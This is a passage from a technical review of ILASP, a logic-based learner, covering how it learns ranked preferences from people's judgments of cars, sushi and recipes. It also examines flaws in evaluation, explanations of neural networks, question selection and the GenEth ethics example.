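4. prefers sedans to SUVs

Qomariyah and Kazakov list the ten cars, so it is possible to work out how this theory ranks them. Engine capacities appear here in litres, although ASP needs whole numbers, such as tenths of a litre:

| Rank | Car | Description | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | Automatic hybrid sedan | 0 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 |
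| 2nd | 2 | Automatic hybrid sedan | 0 | −1 | 5.5 | −1 |
| 3rd | 8 | Automatic hybrid SUV | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4th | 6 | Automatic hybrid SUV | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5th | 9 | Automatic non-hybrid sedan | 1 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 6th | 1 | Manual non-hybrid SUV | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7th | 5 | Manual non-hybrid SUV | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8th | 3 | Manual non-hybrid sedan | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | −1 |
| 9th | 10 | Automatic non-hybrid SUV | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
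| 10th | 4 | Manual non-hybrid sedan | 1 | 0 | 6.2 | −1 |

The preference for hybrids decides 24 of the 45 pairs, the one about automatic sedans decides another 9, and the one about engine size decides 11. The fourth priority decides only the remaining pair, car 3 against car 10.

In this theory, "prefers sedans to SUVs" depends on that single comparison between car 3, a manual sedan, and car 10, an automatic SUV. An equally short constraint, "prefers manual cars", would explain the same judgment, but the two constraints would rank many cars outside the survey differently.

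### Held-out judgments that follow from the others

Law and colleagues point out that the standard way of splitting the judgments is flawed because a held-out judgment can follow from the training judgments. Suppose the training judgments include "car 7 is better than car 2" and "car 2 is better than car 8", and the held-out judgment is "car 7 is better than car 8". Weak constraints always produce a transitive ordering, so any theory that reproduces the first two judgments will also predict the third, even if its constraints have nothing to do with the person's real priorities.

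If ten options are ranked consistently and the split is random, an estimated 77% of the held-out judgments already follow from the training judgments through this leak. Nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours in the ranking, and no other judgments can determine their order. Eight pairs have one option between them, and their order follows from the training judgments about 84% of the time. The order of the other 28 pairs almost always follows.

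A predictor could therefore ignore the attributes, apply transitivity, guess at random on the remaining 23% and be right about 88% of the time. On sushi, where all the rankings were consistent, this is better than any method in the table. On cars it is about the same as ILASP3's 0.880, although the estimate is rougher because some participants contradicted themselves. The tested methods can score lower because they must describe rankings using attributes, and a short theory can't always reproduce every training judgment. But their accuracy on this split is weak evidence that they learned the participants' priorities.

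Qomariyah and Kazakov's 2018 paper introduces a logic-based learner called APARELL, which scored 0.846 on cars and 0.814 on sushi, below ILASP3 on both. APARELL scored 0.815 on the full sushi survey of 5,000 people, so the smaller sample of 60 seems to have been typical. Qomariyah and Kazakov accept that transitivity may have distorted the accuracy figures, but argue that the comparison between methods is still fair because all of them used the same data.

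This argument assumes that every method can exploit the leak equally. APARELL adds all the judgments that follow by transitivity to its training examples, and ILASP3's theories are transitive by construction. The support vector machine and the decision tree classify each pair separately, so their predictions need not be transitive. The leak may therefore account for some of ILASP3's lead over those two methods.

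Law and colleagues also ran a harder test on the car data. They left out all nine judgments about one car, learned from the 36 judgments about the others and predicted the missing nine. Transitivity can't help here, because the training data contain no comparison with that car, and a method that ignored the attributes would score only 0.5. ILASP3 scored 0.863, or nearly eight correct comparisons out of nine, which is much better evidence than its 0.880 on the easier test. This score is also higher than the other methods' scores on the easier test, but nobody in these studies ran those methods on the harder one.

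A method could do well even on this test without fully understanding someone's priorities. Eight of the ten cars have a partner that differs only in engine size, as cars 7 and 2 do. A crude method could rank an unseen car next to its partner. If the first participant's judgments followed the ranking in the table above, this method would get at least eight of nine comparisons right for six of those cars. Comparing ILASP3 with such a method would show how much ILASP3 gains by learning priorities. The sushi experiment has no test on unseen items.

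### Later methods on the same surveys

The methods in the 2017 comparison were standard ones, and later work on the sushi survey used stronger statistical models. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) tests models based on Gaussian processes, which estimate a numerical score for each item along with the uncertainty in that score. For 100 randomly chosen people, the models learned from 20 judgments per person and predicted another 25:

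| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One set of scores shared by everyone | 0.65 |
| Separate scores for each person | 0.83 |
| Personal scores that also draw on other people's judgments, without using any attributes | 0.85 |

ILASP3's 0.84 is in the same range, but it was trained on about twice as many judgments per person. The people and the split also differed, so these figures can't establish which method is better. Transitivity can help in this test too, but the last row shows that a model can predict these rankings well with no information about the sushi except which piece is which.

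The low score for shared preferences supports learning a separate theory for each person, as Law and colleagues did. But ILASP3 then can't use what it learned from one person to help with the next. This matters most when there are few judgments to learn from. With only five training judgments per person, the 2019 model that combined personal and shared information scored 0.71, compared with 0.67 for separate scores.

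Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, trained one neural network on everyone's choices in the car data, with details such as age and region as additional inputs. It scored 0.688, compared with 0.618 for a standard linear model. Comparing these scores with ILASP3's, which is far higher, would be misleading because ILASP3 fitted a separate theory to each person, using about 40 of that person's judgments, while the neural network had to fit everyone at once.

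None of these later studies includes ILASP. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) evaluates ILASP4 on synthetic data and refers readers to the earlier experiments for real preferences, so it doesn't show whether the newer algorithm predicts people's preferences any better. For a given task and score, both algorithms return an optimal theory, so they could differ in accuracy only by returning different optimal theories.

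The surveys are also small compared with most real decisions. The cars have four attributes and the sushi has seven, and each person judged only ten items. A car buyer would consider many more features, and each added feature enlarges the hypothesis space and slows the search. Fossemò and colleagues, who cite the 2018 results as a reason for choosing ILASP, ran into this problem with recipes.

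## The recipe study: human rankings, neural networks and running time

In April 2026, Fossemò and colleagues used ILASP to learn people's priorities from their rankings of recipes, much as in the car and sushi surveys, and to explain neural networks that had already learned to predict those rankings. The recipes have 48 features, far more than the cars or the sushi, and running time became the main obstacle.

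The 2026 study grew out of two smaller ones. In 2020, members of the group used ILASP to explain support vector machines trained on preferences. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022) introduced the recipes and the neural networks in *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*, but tried only to explain each network as a whole. The 2026 study repeats those experiments on the final dataset and adds explanations of single predictions.

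### From three sorted lists to 210 labels

The recipes are the 100 savoury dishes with the most votes on GialloZafferano, an Italian cookery site. The data include each recipe's course, cost, difficulty and preparation time, and the importance to the dish of each of 36 ingredient classes and nine preparation methods. For ILASP, the researchers merged the 36 classes into 12 groups, such as meat, pasta and dairy, to shorten the search.

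Each of the 54 participants ranked 21 recipes. The survey software could sort only ten items at a time, so participants sorted three overlapping lists of ten, with nine recipes in two lists and the other twelve in one. Each participant directly compared 126 of the 210 possible pairs this way, and the researchers inferred other preferences by transitivity across the lists. They labelled a pair "uncertain" if two lists contradicted each other, if the chains of inference conflicted, or if no chain connected the two recipes. On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs, or about 37 of the 210, were uncertain.

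Few of these labels show that the person was undecided. Only nine pairs appear in two lists, so direct contradictions account for at most nine of the 37. The rest come from conflicting or missing chains. Suppose a participant's favourite recipes in the first and second lists each appear in only one list. Nothing ranks above either recipe, so no chain can connect them, and the pair is labelled "uncertain" even if the person clearly prefers one. The description of the published data, *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* (2022), uses both "indifference" and "uncertainty" for this label. The researchers entered these pairs in ILASP as ties.

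### Two ways to reduce the features

In this study, a numerical feature can earn a reward or a penalty, alone or in combination with one of five courses, at any of five priority levels. That makes at least 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 candidate rules per feature. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that replaces the original features with new ones called components. Each component is a weighted sum:

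PCⱼ = w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + ... + wₖⱼxₖ

Here xᵢ is a recipe's value for feature i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature in component j. The first component captures as much of the variation among the recipes as a single weighted sum can. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If most pasta recipes involve boiling, for example, one component can represent much of the variation in the pasta and boiling features.

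In what the researchers call the indirect approach, ILASP still receives original features, and PCA only helps to select them. A feature stays if its weight is unusually large in at least one of the first n components:

|wᵢⱼ| ≥ μⱼ + 2σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute weights in component j. With n = 8, this keeps 15 of the 48 features, and with n = 17 it keeps 34. The first eight components account for only about 49% of the variance in the data, and the first 17 for about 76%.

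In the direct approach, ILASP receives the components themselves and learns rules like this one from 2022:

```
:~ value(pc0,V1). [V1@1, V1]
```

The rule penalises recipes with a high value on the first component, `pc0`. To interpret the rule, the researchers look up the features with the largest weights in that component. But the rule uses the whole weighted sum, so a summary of a few features describes a slightly different rule. The reader also has to check the signs of the weights. If a component were 0.7 × pasta − 0.7 × meat, the rule would favour less pasta and more meat. It would not show which preference mattered to the person, and nobody could correct one without changing the other.

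Neither approach uses the participant's judgments when reducing the features. PCA finds features that vary together across recipes, and these may have little to do with what the participant likes. If the indirect approach drops the feature that a participant cares about most, ILASP can't learn a priority that involves it.

### Learning from people's own rankings

To learn directly from people's rankings, ILASP used 157 of each person's 210 labelled pairs and predicted the other 53. Because of the long running times, the researchers included only the ten people whose neural networks were most accurate. The averages were:

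| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time (seconds) | Constraints learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with 8 components | 77.52% | 48.99% | 50.86% | 155,306 | 5.0 |
| 5 components | 71.44% | 42.05% | 36.96% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 components | 71.80% | 42.24% | 38.03% | 25 | 1.9 |
| 15 components | 72.09% | 42.24% | 38.17% | 40 | 1.9 |
| 20 components | 72.41% | 42.81% | 37.79% | 59 | 2.0 |

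ILASP needed about 43 hours per person with the original features. With five components it needed less than six seconds, but accuracy was six percentage points lower. The original features were not more accurate in the 2022 experiments, where Fossemò and colleagues reported 73.51% accuracy after about three hours with selected features and 74.87% after 39 seconds with 20 components.

For a given label, precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that the theory labels correctly. Both are far below the accuracy, probably because the theories miss most of the uncertain pairs. If the recall figure is an average over the three labels, a theory could reach 51% by correctly labelling 76% of the pairs with each of the other two labels and none of the uncertain pairs. Fossemò and colleagues had already noticed this weakness. A theory predicts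 "uncertain" only when two recipes have equal penalties at every level, which is rare if the penalties depend on amounts of several ingredients.

The accuracy figure may also be higher than the share of pairs that ILASP got right. Fossemò and colleagues explain that the imbalance between labels affects accuracy less because it counts "true negatives". This suggests that they scored each label separately, as present or absent, and averaged the three results. A wrong prediction then counts as an error for two labels, the predicted one and the correct one, but as a success for the third. If a share e of the pairs is wrong, the score is

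1 − 2e/3.

On this scale, 77.52% would mean that about 66% of the pairs were right, and random guessing among the three labels would score 56%. The average recall of 51% supports this reading, because if the two strict labels each cover about 41% of the pairs, at most about 63% of the pairs can be right.

The neural networks' average accuracy of 82.72% can't be compared directly with ILASP's 77.52%. The networks' figure covers all the participants, while ILASP's covers only the ten with the best networks, so the real gap may be much wider than five points. The networks also received information on all 36 classes of ingredient. Their precision (83.26%) and recall (82.43%) are so close to their accuracy that the researchers probably averaged them differently. Transitivity probably helped both methods, as it did with cars and sushi, because the training and test pairs involve the same 21 recipes.

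### Explaining a whole network

Each participant's neural network takes a pair of recipes and predicts which one the person prefers, or that the order is uncertain. To explain a network as a whole, the researchers sampled pairs of recipes, recorded its predictions and entered them in ILASP as brave orderings with a penalty of 1. They then compared the learned theory with the network on 105 other pairs to measure the theory's fidelity. Fidelity is agreement with the network rather than with the person, so a theory with high fidelity also reproduces the network's mistakes.

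This method requires only the ability to query a trained network, so it can work even when the original data are private or lost. The average fidelity and running time for the ten networks were:

| Features | 45 training pairs | 105 training pairs | 190 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 66.60%, 72 s | 71.62%, 6,102 s | 64.95%, 22,211 s |
| Selected with 17 components | 67.68%, 69 s | 71.81%, 2,617 s | 65.59%, 12,106 s |
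| Selected with 8 components | 68.19%, 64 s | 73.65%, 971 s | 65.78%, 6,802 s |
| 10 components | 70.22%, 4.5 s | 72.44%, 13 s | 69.33%, 25 s |

The theories are at best rough summaries of the networks. If fidelity uses the same scale as accuracy, scores of 65% to 74% mean that the theories matched 47% to 61% of the networks' predictions.

Fidelity was lower with 190 pairs than with 105. Fossemò and colleagues found that the larger sample was less similar to the networks' training data, so the networks may have made more errors on it. They think this happened by chance. The three sample sizes equal the number of pairs among 10, 15 and 20 recipes, and in 2022 the group built its samples by drawing recipes and pairing them. If it did so again, even the largest sample covers only 20 of the 100 recipes, and the choice of recipes could easily affect the result. Each network had also learned from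 only 21 recipes, so most of the 100 were new to it.

Without reduction, the average running time rose from just over a minute with 45 pairs to more than six hours with 190. The researchers call this growth exponential, but their averages don't quite fit. The time increased 84-fold from 45 to 105 pairs, but less than fourfold from 105 to 190. Exponential growth at the earlier rate would have produced a more than 500-fold increase over that second range.

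The length of the theories may explain why the growth in running time slowed. More pairs can justify more constraints, which lengthens the search. The average theory had 3.5 constraints with 45 pairs and 5.0 with both 105 and 190. Five was the maximum in this study, so the additional pairs could not make the theories any longer.

Running time also rose steeply with the number of priority levels. Going from one level to five raised fidelity by about 11% to 13%, while precision and recall generally fell. The researchers considered four levels the best compromise but used five to study more complex theories.

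With ten components and 190 pairs, ILASP ran almost 900 times faster than with all the original features. With 20 components it took only a minute, far less than with the 15 selected features. Fossemò and colleagues attribute the speedup to the components being uncorrelated, which they think gives ILASP a simpler space to search. The resulting theories are also much shorter, averaging fewer than two constraints, and this may explain some of the speedup.

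### Reading one of the theories

This is a typical theory learned from a network's predictions:

```
:~ value(dairies,V1), category(3). [V1@5, V1]
:~ value(stewing,V1). [V1@4, V1]
:~ value(difficulty,V1). [-V1@3, V1]
:~ value(meat,V1). [-V1@2, V1]
:~ value(vegetables,V1). [-V1@1, V1]
```

Category 3 means a first course, such as a pasta dish. According to the theory, the network first ranks first courses with dairy below other recipes, then ranks stewed recipes lower. After that, it ranks recipes higher for difficulty, meat and vegetables, in that order of priority. Vegetables are at level 1 and only break ties, but a reader who started at level 1, as the paper's explanation of weak constraints suggests, would conclude that they matter most.

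The first constraint has a side effect like the one in the akami theory from the sushi study. Spaghetti alla carbonara is a first course with cheese, so it gets a penalty at level 5, which starters and second courses never get. The theory therefore ranks carbonara below every starter and second course, including stews and dishes with plenty of cheese. A reader who took the constraint to mean "less dairy is better among first courses" would miss this effect.

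The theory describes a network's predictions, which may not match the participant's own priorities. The survey also asked participants to rate ingredients and cooking methods, so the theory can be checked separately against their ratings.

### Explaining a single prediction

A local explanation covers one prediction and others close to it. The researchers chose 100 pairs of recipes for each network. For each pair, they created up to 190 altered copies by adding random noise to the features of both recipes, labelled the copies with the network, and used ILASP to learn a theory from those labels. They then tested whether the theory predicted the network's label for the original pair. They wanted closer copies to have more influence, but the penalty they describe is each copy's distance from the original pair, which would give the most weight to the copies furthest away.

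The results depended heavily on the amount of noise. A noise level of 1 equals one standard deviation of a feature. With 105 copies and features selected with eight components, the averages were:

| Noise | Fidelity | Constraints learned | Time per prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.82% | 2.57 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 86.09% | 1.43 | 192 |
| 0.01 | 96.77% | 1.06 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 98.06% | 1.00 | 3.9 |

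The task is very easy when the noise is tiny, which makes a fidelity of 98% less impressive. The copies are then almost identical to the original pair, and the network can give over 90% of them the same label. Suppose the network ranks carbonara above roast chicken. A reward for pasta would reproduce that label on nearly all the copies, and so would a reward for eggs, or a penalty for meat if the chicken dish contains more of it. Each of these rules has one condition, so nothing leads ILASP to choose the one that reflects how the network made its prediction.

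At a noise level of 0.1, fidelity was 79.89% with no reduction, 86.09% with features selected using eight components and 94.18% with those selected using 17. The researchers suggest that removing minor features helps ILASP find the important ones, but that doesn't explain why the stricter selection, with eight components, did worse than the one with 17.

For 5% to 10% of the pairs, ILASP returned an empty theory, usually because the network had labelled at least 90% of the copies "uncertain". The researchers left these cases out of the results because they saw no clear way to test an empty theory. But an empty theory has no weak constraints, so it ranks all recipes equally, which is how this study represents "uncertain". The empty theories were therefore probably right about most of these pairs, and leaving them out may have understated how well ILASP predicted that label.

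Computing many local explanations also takes a long time. With 190 copies and a noise level of 0.1, each explanation took about 402 seconds. Explaining all 105 test pairs one at a time would take nearly 12 hours, while a single global theory covering them all took less than two hours.

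## Checking whether the learned priorities are the right ones

A theory can match a person's judgments and still list the wrong priorities. In an earlier example, ILASP's hypothesis space led it to infer that a traveller preferred to avoid buses through high-crime areas, although the traveller didn't care about crime. Testing the theory on further judgments reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different priorities often lead to the same choices.

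### Three explanations of two judgments

The four journeys in ILASP's documentation come with two judgments: a is better than b, and c and d are equally good. The three-level theory published there (avoid walks through high-crime areas, then buses, then walking) needed more orderings than these. If the two judgments are all the evidence, two much simpler theories fit as well:

```
Walking   :~ leg_mode(L,walk), leg_distance(L,D). [D@1, L, D]
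Crime     :~ leg_crime_rating(L,C). [C@1, L, C]
```

Walking penalises each metre on foot. Crime adds up the crime ratings of all the legs, including those by bus. The penalties are:

| Journey | Three-level theory (levels 3, 2, 1) | Walking | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1, 500 | 500 | 6 |
| b | 1, 1, 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| c | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| d | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 6 |

The three-level theory has six conditions, Walking has two and Crime has one, so ILASP would return Crime if the hypothesis space allowed ratings as weights. The space of 117 journey rules doesn't allow this, and Walking is the shortest theory in it that fits. One line in the mode declarations, `#weight(rating)`, therefore determines whether the traveller seems to care about crime or walking.

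### Finding a question that separates the theories

The two judgments leave four pairs of journeys that nobody has compared. The theories make these predictions about which is better:

| Pair | Three-level theory | Walking | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | a | c | Equal |
| a and d | a | d | Equal |
| b and c | c | c | c |
| b and d | d | d | d |

Whatever the traveller answers about a and c, only one of the three theories will survive. If the answer about b and c is c, all three survive. Choosing questions in this way is a form of active learning, in which the learner decides what to ask. *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures* (2017) calls the set of hypotheses that fit all the answers so far the version space, and points out that there is no sense in asking about something on which they all agree. For ILASP, the procedure would be:

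1. Learn a shortest theory from the judgments so far.
2. Look for other theories that fit and are about as short.
3. Find two situations that these theories rank differently.
4. Ask the person to compare them, add the answer as an ordering example, and start again.

If ratings can be used as weights and the traveller prefers a to c, Walking and Crime are ruled out, but ILASP still wouldn't return the three-level theory. The shortest theories that fit use only two conditions, combining the number of buses with the total crime rating. Either can have the higher priority, or both can be at the same level.

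The question about b and c is now useful. The theory that puts buses first ranks b above c, the one that puts crime first ranks c above b, and the one with a single level ranks them equally. If the traveller chooses c, "crime first, then buses" remains. It ranks the four journeys as the three-level theory does: a first, c and d joint second, and b last. Only a new journey can distinguish these two theories. One option is journey e, which is the same as a except that its bus goes through an area with a rating of 5. Its ratings add up to 7, so "crime first" ranks c above e. The three-level theory ranks e, which involves one bus fewer, above c.

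Step 2 takes some work because later versions of ILASP return only one theory. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) mentions that users can set the cost of each rule. Raising the cost of the rules in the first theory, or deleting them from the search space, makes ILASP look for an alternative theory.

Another way is to try out the possible answers. The user takes a pair that nobody has judged and runs ILASP three times, adding a different verdict each time. The length of each result shows how many conditions it takes to accommodate that verdict. With the original two judgments and ratings as weights, the lengths are:

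| Verdict added | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 2 | 2 |
| Equal | 1 | 2 |
| Second is better | 2 | 1 |

c ranked above b under all three theories, but one more condition is enough to fit either of the other verdicts. Asking about this pair was therefore worthwhile from the start, which was hard to see when comparing only three theories. A pair is a poor choice if two of the three possible verdicts would need much longer theories.

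Testing every pair of ten options this way takes 135 runs. That is practical for journeys, where a run takes a few seconds, but not for the recipe study's original features, where each run took about 43 hours. According to ILASP's list of command-line options, `--cache-path` lets versions 2i, 3 and 4 continue an old task with new examples instead of starting over.

No published version of ILASP seems to ask a person questions. Law and colleagues compare ILASP2i with active learners because both work from counterexamples, but ILASP2i searches for them only among the examples already in the task, rather than getting them from someone who knows the right answer, as an active learner does.

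### Which theories ordering examples can tell apart

The procedure works only if a separating question exists. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs*, worked out when it does. In their terms, a type of learning task can distinguish hypothesis H₁ from H₂ if some set of examples accepts H₁ and rejects H₂. Let ord(P) record how program P orders every pair of its answer sets. If both hypotheses contain only weak constraints, ordering examples with contexts can distinguish them exactly when there is a context C such that

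ord(B ∪ H₁ ∪ C) ≠ ord(B ∪ H₂ ∪ C),

where B is the background knowledge. In other words, if two theories would ever rank two describable situations differently, some ordering example can separate them.

The context matters here. The 2015 paper by Law and colleagues has an interview timetable with two courses, c1 and c2, and a learned theory whose top priority is to avoid interviews for c1. An equally short theory penalises interviews that are not for c2:

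```
:~ assign(D,S), type(D,S,c1). [1@2, D, S]
:~ assign(D,S), not type(D,S,c2). [1@2, D, S]
```

With only two courses, each of the 512 timetables gets the same penalty from both constraints, so no question about those timetables can tell the constraints apart. If the department adds a third course, the first constraint ignores it and the second penalises every interview for it. A context containing one slot for a third course would let the user ask about this in advance. The academic could also choose between the constraints by reading them, since "I dislike course 1" and "I only want to interview for course 2" are clearly different.

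The result also depends on having an equality operator. In an example from Law's 2018 thesis, one hypothesis ranks heads and tails equally and another penalises heads. If people can only answer "better", no example can be satisfied by the first hypothesis but not the second, because the first satisfies no strict ordering. This is another reason to let people answer "no difference".

Answers also accumulate, because a set of examples that separates the right theory from one rival can be combined with a set that separates it from another to rule out both. Each answer therefore eliminates theories for good, and a finite hypothesis space must eventually shrink to theories that rank all describable situations alike. If no theory is left, the space doesn't contain the person's priorities. Some separating questions may be odd, since telling a strict priority from a heavy weight can require asking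 about an extremely long walk.

This guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. A single wrong answer could eliminate the right theory, so giving the answers finite example penalties is safer.

### Agreement with people's own ratings

The recipe study by Fossemò and colleagues checked this more directly, because a theory may predict a person's choice correctly even when the person had a different reason for it. Participants had also rated ingredients, cooking methods and other features from 1 to 10, and the study used these ratings to build a reference theory for each learned theory. The reference theory contains the same features, but the participant's ratings set the sign and priority level of each constraint. The score is how often the two theories give a pair of recipes the same label.

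For theories learned from people's own rankings, the score was 60.13% with the original features and between 54% and 63% with principal components. Two unrelated theories that rarely produce ties would agree on about half of all pairs, which would give a score of about 50% if the study counted pairs directly, but about 67% on the per-label scale that its accuracy figures seem to use. A score of 60% could therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

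The conversion from ratings to priorities also has problems. For a rating G, the published formula is:

g = 5 − G  
m = g if g > 0, and m = g − 1 otherwise

The priority level is the absolute value of m. A positive m produces a penalty and a negative m a reward:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
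| Level | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Fossemò and colleagues intended the levels to run from 1 to 5, but a rating of 10 gives level 6, while a rating of 1 gives only level 4. Strong likes therefore outrank strong dislikes. Suppose someone rates pasta 10 and mushrooms 1, and both features are in the learned theory. The reference theory then prefers pasta with mushrooms to a dish with slightly less pasta and no mushrooms, which is hardly what this person would order. (The paper's worked example puts a rating of 7 at level 2 instead of level 3, so the researchers' code may differ from the formula.)

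Even with a better scale, the score would miss some errors. If a participant mainly wants to avoid seafood but the learned theory doesn't mention it, the reference theory doesn't either, so the score doesn't reflect the omission. The formula also leaves out the survey's questions about combinations, such as liking fish and frying but not fried fish. A rating measures how much someone likes a feature, not its priority, since a person may love cheese and still choose between dishes by cost.

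A simpler check would compare only the signs. If a theory rewards difficult recipes but the participant prefers simple cooking, something is wrong, whatever the priority levels are.

### What a readable theory allows people to do

Reading a theory can reveal mistakes that testing it against the existing judgments can't. The three-level journey theory has no constraint that applies to bicycles. A journey made entirely by bicycle therefore has no penalty at any level, even if it covers 40 kilometres through the most dangerous parts of the city, and no other journey can rank above it. None of the four journeys includes a bicycle, so a perfect score on them would not expose the gap.

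Users can also calculate the effect of an edit before making it. For the first participant in the car survey, the top priority was a preference for hybrids, which decides 24 of the 45 comparisons. Deleting that constraint would reverse four of them and turn three into ties. In the other 17, the hybrid would still win because it is an automatic sedan or has a smaller engine. The participant could look at the seven changed pairs to decide whether the edit is right.

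If a user approves some constraints and rejects others, they can move the approved ones into the background knowledge, where ILASP allows weak constraints. ILASP will then apply the approved constraints with every hypothesis it considers while it learns the rest.

All of this requires people to understand the constraints. Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs*, express a common view when they write that symbolic rules are easier for users to understand, verify and even edit. Experiments with other kinds of logic rules give this view some support:

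- *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested people with no training in logic on reading and writing formal queries about how an agent behaves over time. Each question had four options, and participants did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.
- In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people saw a robot's view of the road and a logic program extracted from its neural network, then guessed how it would steer. They were right more than half the time, the rate expected by chance, but the paper describes this as a minimal experiment.
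- *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) recalls that learned rules improved people's understanding of simple classification tasks, but that explanations had both helpful and harmful effects when people were learning a game. In its own trials, people understood more when they met simple concepts before complex ones.

The way a program is organised matters too. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study that timed people as they used definitions such as "grandfather" and "ancestor" to answer questions about a family tree. The results partly confirmed that programs are easier to understand when intermediate concepts make them shorter, although the concepts must mean something to the reader. An ILASP user could therefore define a predicate such as `risky_walk(L)` in the background knowledge and let the weak constraints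 refer to it.

None of these experiments involved weak constraints, and no published study seems to. Weak constraints may well be harder to read than ordinary rules, because the reader has to combine signs, weights and priority levels across several lines. Even Fossemò and colleagues, who work with ASP, reversed the order of the levels when explaining them.

A direct test would be easy to run. Participants could read a learned theory, predict how it ranks pairs of new journeys, and look for a false constraint the researchers had planted. A second group could do the same with the theory written in ordinary language. Fossemò and colleagues plan to translate ILASP's theories automatically so that lay users can assess them, but have not yet done so.

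## Using the method on moral judgments

People who can't state a general moral principle may still be sure that one act is worse than another. ILASP could in principle turn such comparisons into ranked priorities, but nobody seems to have published a study that gives it moral comparisons as ordering examples. Its preference tests with real people concern cars and food, and the closest work on moral judgments used other learning systems.

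### GenEth: a principle from pairs of actions

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns a principle of ethical preference through dialogue with ethicists. An ethicist scores each action on a list of duties, using positive integers for how far it satisfies a duty and negative integers for how far it violates one. For each pair of actions, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

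Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. There are five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the difference is (0, 0, 2, −2, 2). The six cases are:

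| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
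| 5. Driver speeds for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver approaches a person without braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle that accepts every comparison in both directions. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects every case with its verdict reversed. If this also excludes a correct verdict, GenEth adds an alternative set of minimums to cover it. From the six cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if the differences meet at least one of these conditions:

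```
lane >= 1
collision >= 1
harm >= 1
speed >= 1 and harm >= -1
lane >= -1 and autonomy >= -1 and speed >= -1 and harm >= -1
```

The fourth line means that preventing speeding justifies an action unless the action is clearly worse at preventing harm. This exception covers the drive to the hospital.

The principle doesn't resolve some obvious conflicts. For example, if the car will hit a pedestrian unless it swerves into an empty lane, staying in lane is preferable by the first line and swerving by the third, so the principle treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine it, and the software suggests what kind of case to add.

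Four weak constraints reproduce the same six judgments. Here `duty(D,V)` means that an action satisfies duty D to degree V:

```
:~ duty(harm,V).     [-V@3, harm]
:~ duty(lane,V).     [-V@2, lane]
:~ duty(speed,V).    [-V@2, speed]
:~ duty(autonomy,V). [-V@1, autonomy]
```

These constraints make the car swerve because the harm constraint has the highest priority. But none of the six cases requires a choice between staying in lane and preventing harm, so a theory with the lane constraint at level 4 would fit them equally well, and it would make the car hit the pedestrian. GenEth's tie at least shows that the cases don't settle whether to swerve, whereas ILASP might return either theory without a warning.

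The two systems also handle contradictions differently. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist to look for a missing feature or use a wider range of scores. If the examples have penalties, ILASP can leave one of the judgments unsatisfied.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions on driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether to press a patient who refuses treatment. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the principles. But about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Of the other four ethicists' 112 answers, 95 (85%) matched. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the principles on every question. Most of the disagreement was about patients who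 refuse treatment.

This test compared verdicts, and the ethicists were not asked whether they accepted the principles. An ethicist could agree with all six driving verdicts and still reject a principle that treats hitting a pedestrian as no worse than leaving the lane.

### Rules for unethical actions

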